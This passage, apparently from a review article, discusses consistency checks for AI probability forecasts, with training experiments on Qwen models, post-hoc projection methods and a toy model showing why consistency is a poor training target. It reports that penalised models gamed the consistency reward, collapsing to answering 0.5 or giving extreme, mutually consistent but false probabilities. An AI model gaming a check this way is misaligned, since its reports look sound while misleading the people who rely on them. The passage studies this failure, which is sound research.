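Simpler checks found few inconsistencies. When Potash asked for the probability of each possible explanation of the evidence, the answers typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. By contrast, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the Negation check more than half the time in the 2024 experiments. The two sets of tasks were very different, but a check that current models nearly always pass can't reveal many of their errors.

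### Training against the bettor

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to avoid Dutch books. In every run, the model learned to answer factual questions. In half of the runs, it also received a penalty equal to the profit that the best bettor could make from inconsistencies between a statement and its negation, and between two formats of the same question.

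The penalty reduced the typical negation violation on new statements from 0.331 to 0.003. But two of the four penalised runs did no better than chance on questions that required combining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two ways in which the model had collapsed. In one, it gave every statement a probability of 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but bore little relation to the truth.

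Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the known truth. In ten new runs, the typical negation violation was 0.0015, and accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. As in the physics experiments, the consistency reward worked much better alongside ground truth. The same settings were less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs still collapsed on factual questions.

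Extreme answers can also make an untrained model look coherent. The original 7-billion-parameter model had almost no violations within a single question format, but it gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1 for most statements. A model that assigns probability 1 to a false statement and 0 to its negation passes the check even though its error is as large as possible.

### Adjusting the numbers or rereading the reasons

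A developer can correct a model's forecasts afterwards instead of training the forecaster. The simplest method is projection, which changes the forecasts as little as possible to satisfy the rules of probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of its weakness. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, projection has replaced a correct first forecast with a wrong one.

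The second forecast's squared error falls by more than the first's rises, so the sum falls from 0² + 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025. Projection had the same advantage with option prices, and Dragonevskiy proves that it improves the total Brier score of inconsistent forecasts in every possible outcome. However, this guarantee applies only to the total Brier score. The forecast for the one question a user cares about may get worse, and so may other measures of accuracy. In Dragonevskiy's tests, projection raised the share of correct true-or-false answers by 8.5 percentage points for pairs of opposite statements but lowered it by 3.3 points for pairs of paraphrases.

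Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind each forecast can help determine which one to change. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and versions with higher or lower thresholds. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and reasons in the group and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained the smaller model on past questions to achieve a low Brier score, obey the rules of probability and stay close to the original forecasts.

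They compared this system with simpler methods and with versions of it that each lacked one component. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Sum violations" are probabilities that should add up to 1 but don't, and "order violations" are cases like the election example.

| Method | Brier score (%) | Sum violations (%) | Order violations (%) |
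|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3 | −86 | −83 |
| Without the consistency penalty in training | −9.7 | −52 | −37 |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7 | −82 | −79 |
| With ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9 | −58 | −50 |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6 | −42 | −53 |
| Projection | −2.8 | −100 | −100 |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |

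The full system improved both accuracy and consistency, but the consistency penalty doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy, because the Brier score was just as good without it. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of that gain, even though the forecasts stayed nearly as consistent. The full system's advantage in accuracy over a plain average of ten forecasts was not statistically significant.

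The last two rows show that perfect consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Projection slightly improved the Brier score, even though it can make individual forecasts less accurate. GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule when told to, but its forecasts became less accurate. Unlike projection, it could make larger changes than necessary.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor target

In a simple model, a check can rank forecasters correctly and still be nearly useless for improving one of them. Suppose the true probability of an event is t, and a forecaster answers t + b + e for the event and 1 − t − b + f for its negation. Here b is a misjudgement of the evidence, which affects both answers, while e and f are separate slips. The two answers add up to 1 + e + f, so checking whether they add up to 1 cannot detect b.

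Suppose that b and the slips are independent and average zero. For a weak forecaster, the standard deviation is 0.2 for b and 0.05 for each slip. For a strong forecaster, both are half as large. The table shows the effect of repairing the weak forecaster's answers by subtracting half of the residual, e + f, from each.

| Forecaster | Average squared residual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
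| Weak | 0.0050 | 0.0425 |
| Strong | 0.0013 | 0.0106 |
| Weak, after repair | 0 | 0.0413 |

Before the repair, the check ranks the two forecasters correctly, as it would any number of forecasters if those with smaller misjudgements also made smaller slips. The repair removes the weak forecaster's residual but lowers its squared error by only 3%. The check now ranks the weak forecaster above the strong one, although the weak forecaster's squared error is almost four times as large.

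Consistency originally correlated with accuracy because better forecasters make both fewer slips and fewer misjudgements. The repair breaks this link by removing inconsistencies without improving judgement. This fits the results of ArbitrageForecaster, which made forecasts more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

Training on the residual can do more damage than this repair does, because nothing in the reward stops the misjudgement b from growing. A model that learns to answer 0.5 to everything eliminates its slips, but if the true probability is 0.9, its misjudgement is now −0.4. Two of Dragonevskiy's runs showed this kind of collapse.

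Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the checks that a model is most likely to fail. They expect that passing many different checks would be difficult without a consistent model of the world. The adversary could catch a model that always answers 0.5, for example, by choosing the checks called But, Cond and CondCond. But no choice of checks would detect misjudgements that were consistent with one another, so training would still need real outcomes to correct them.
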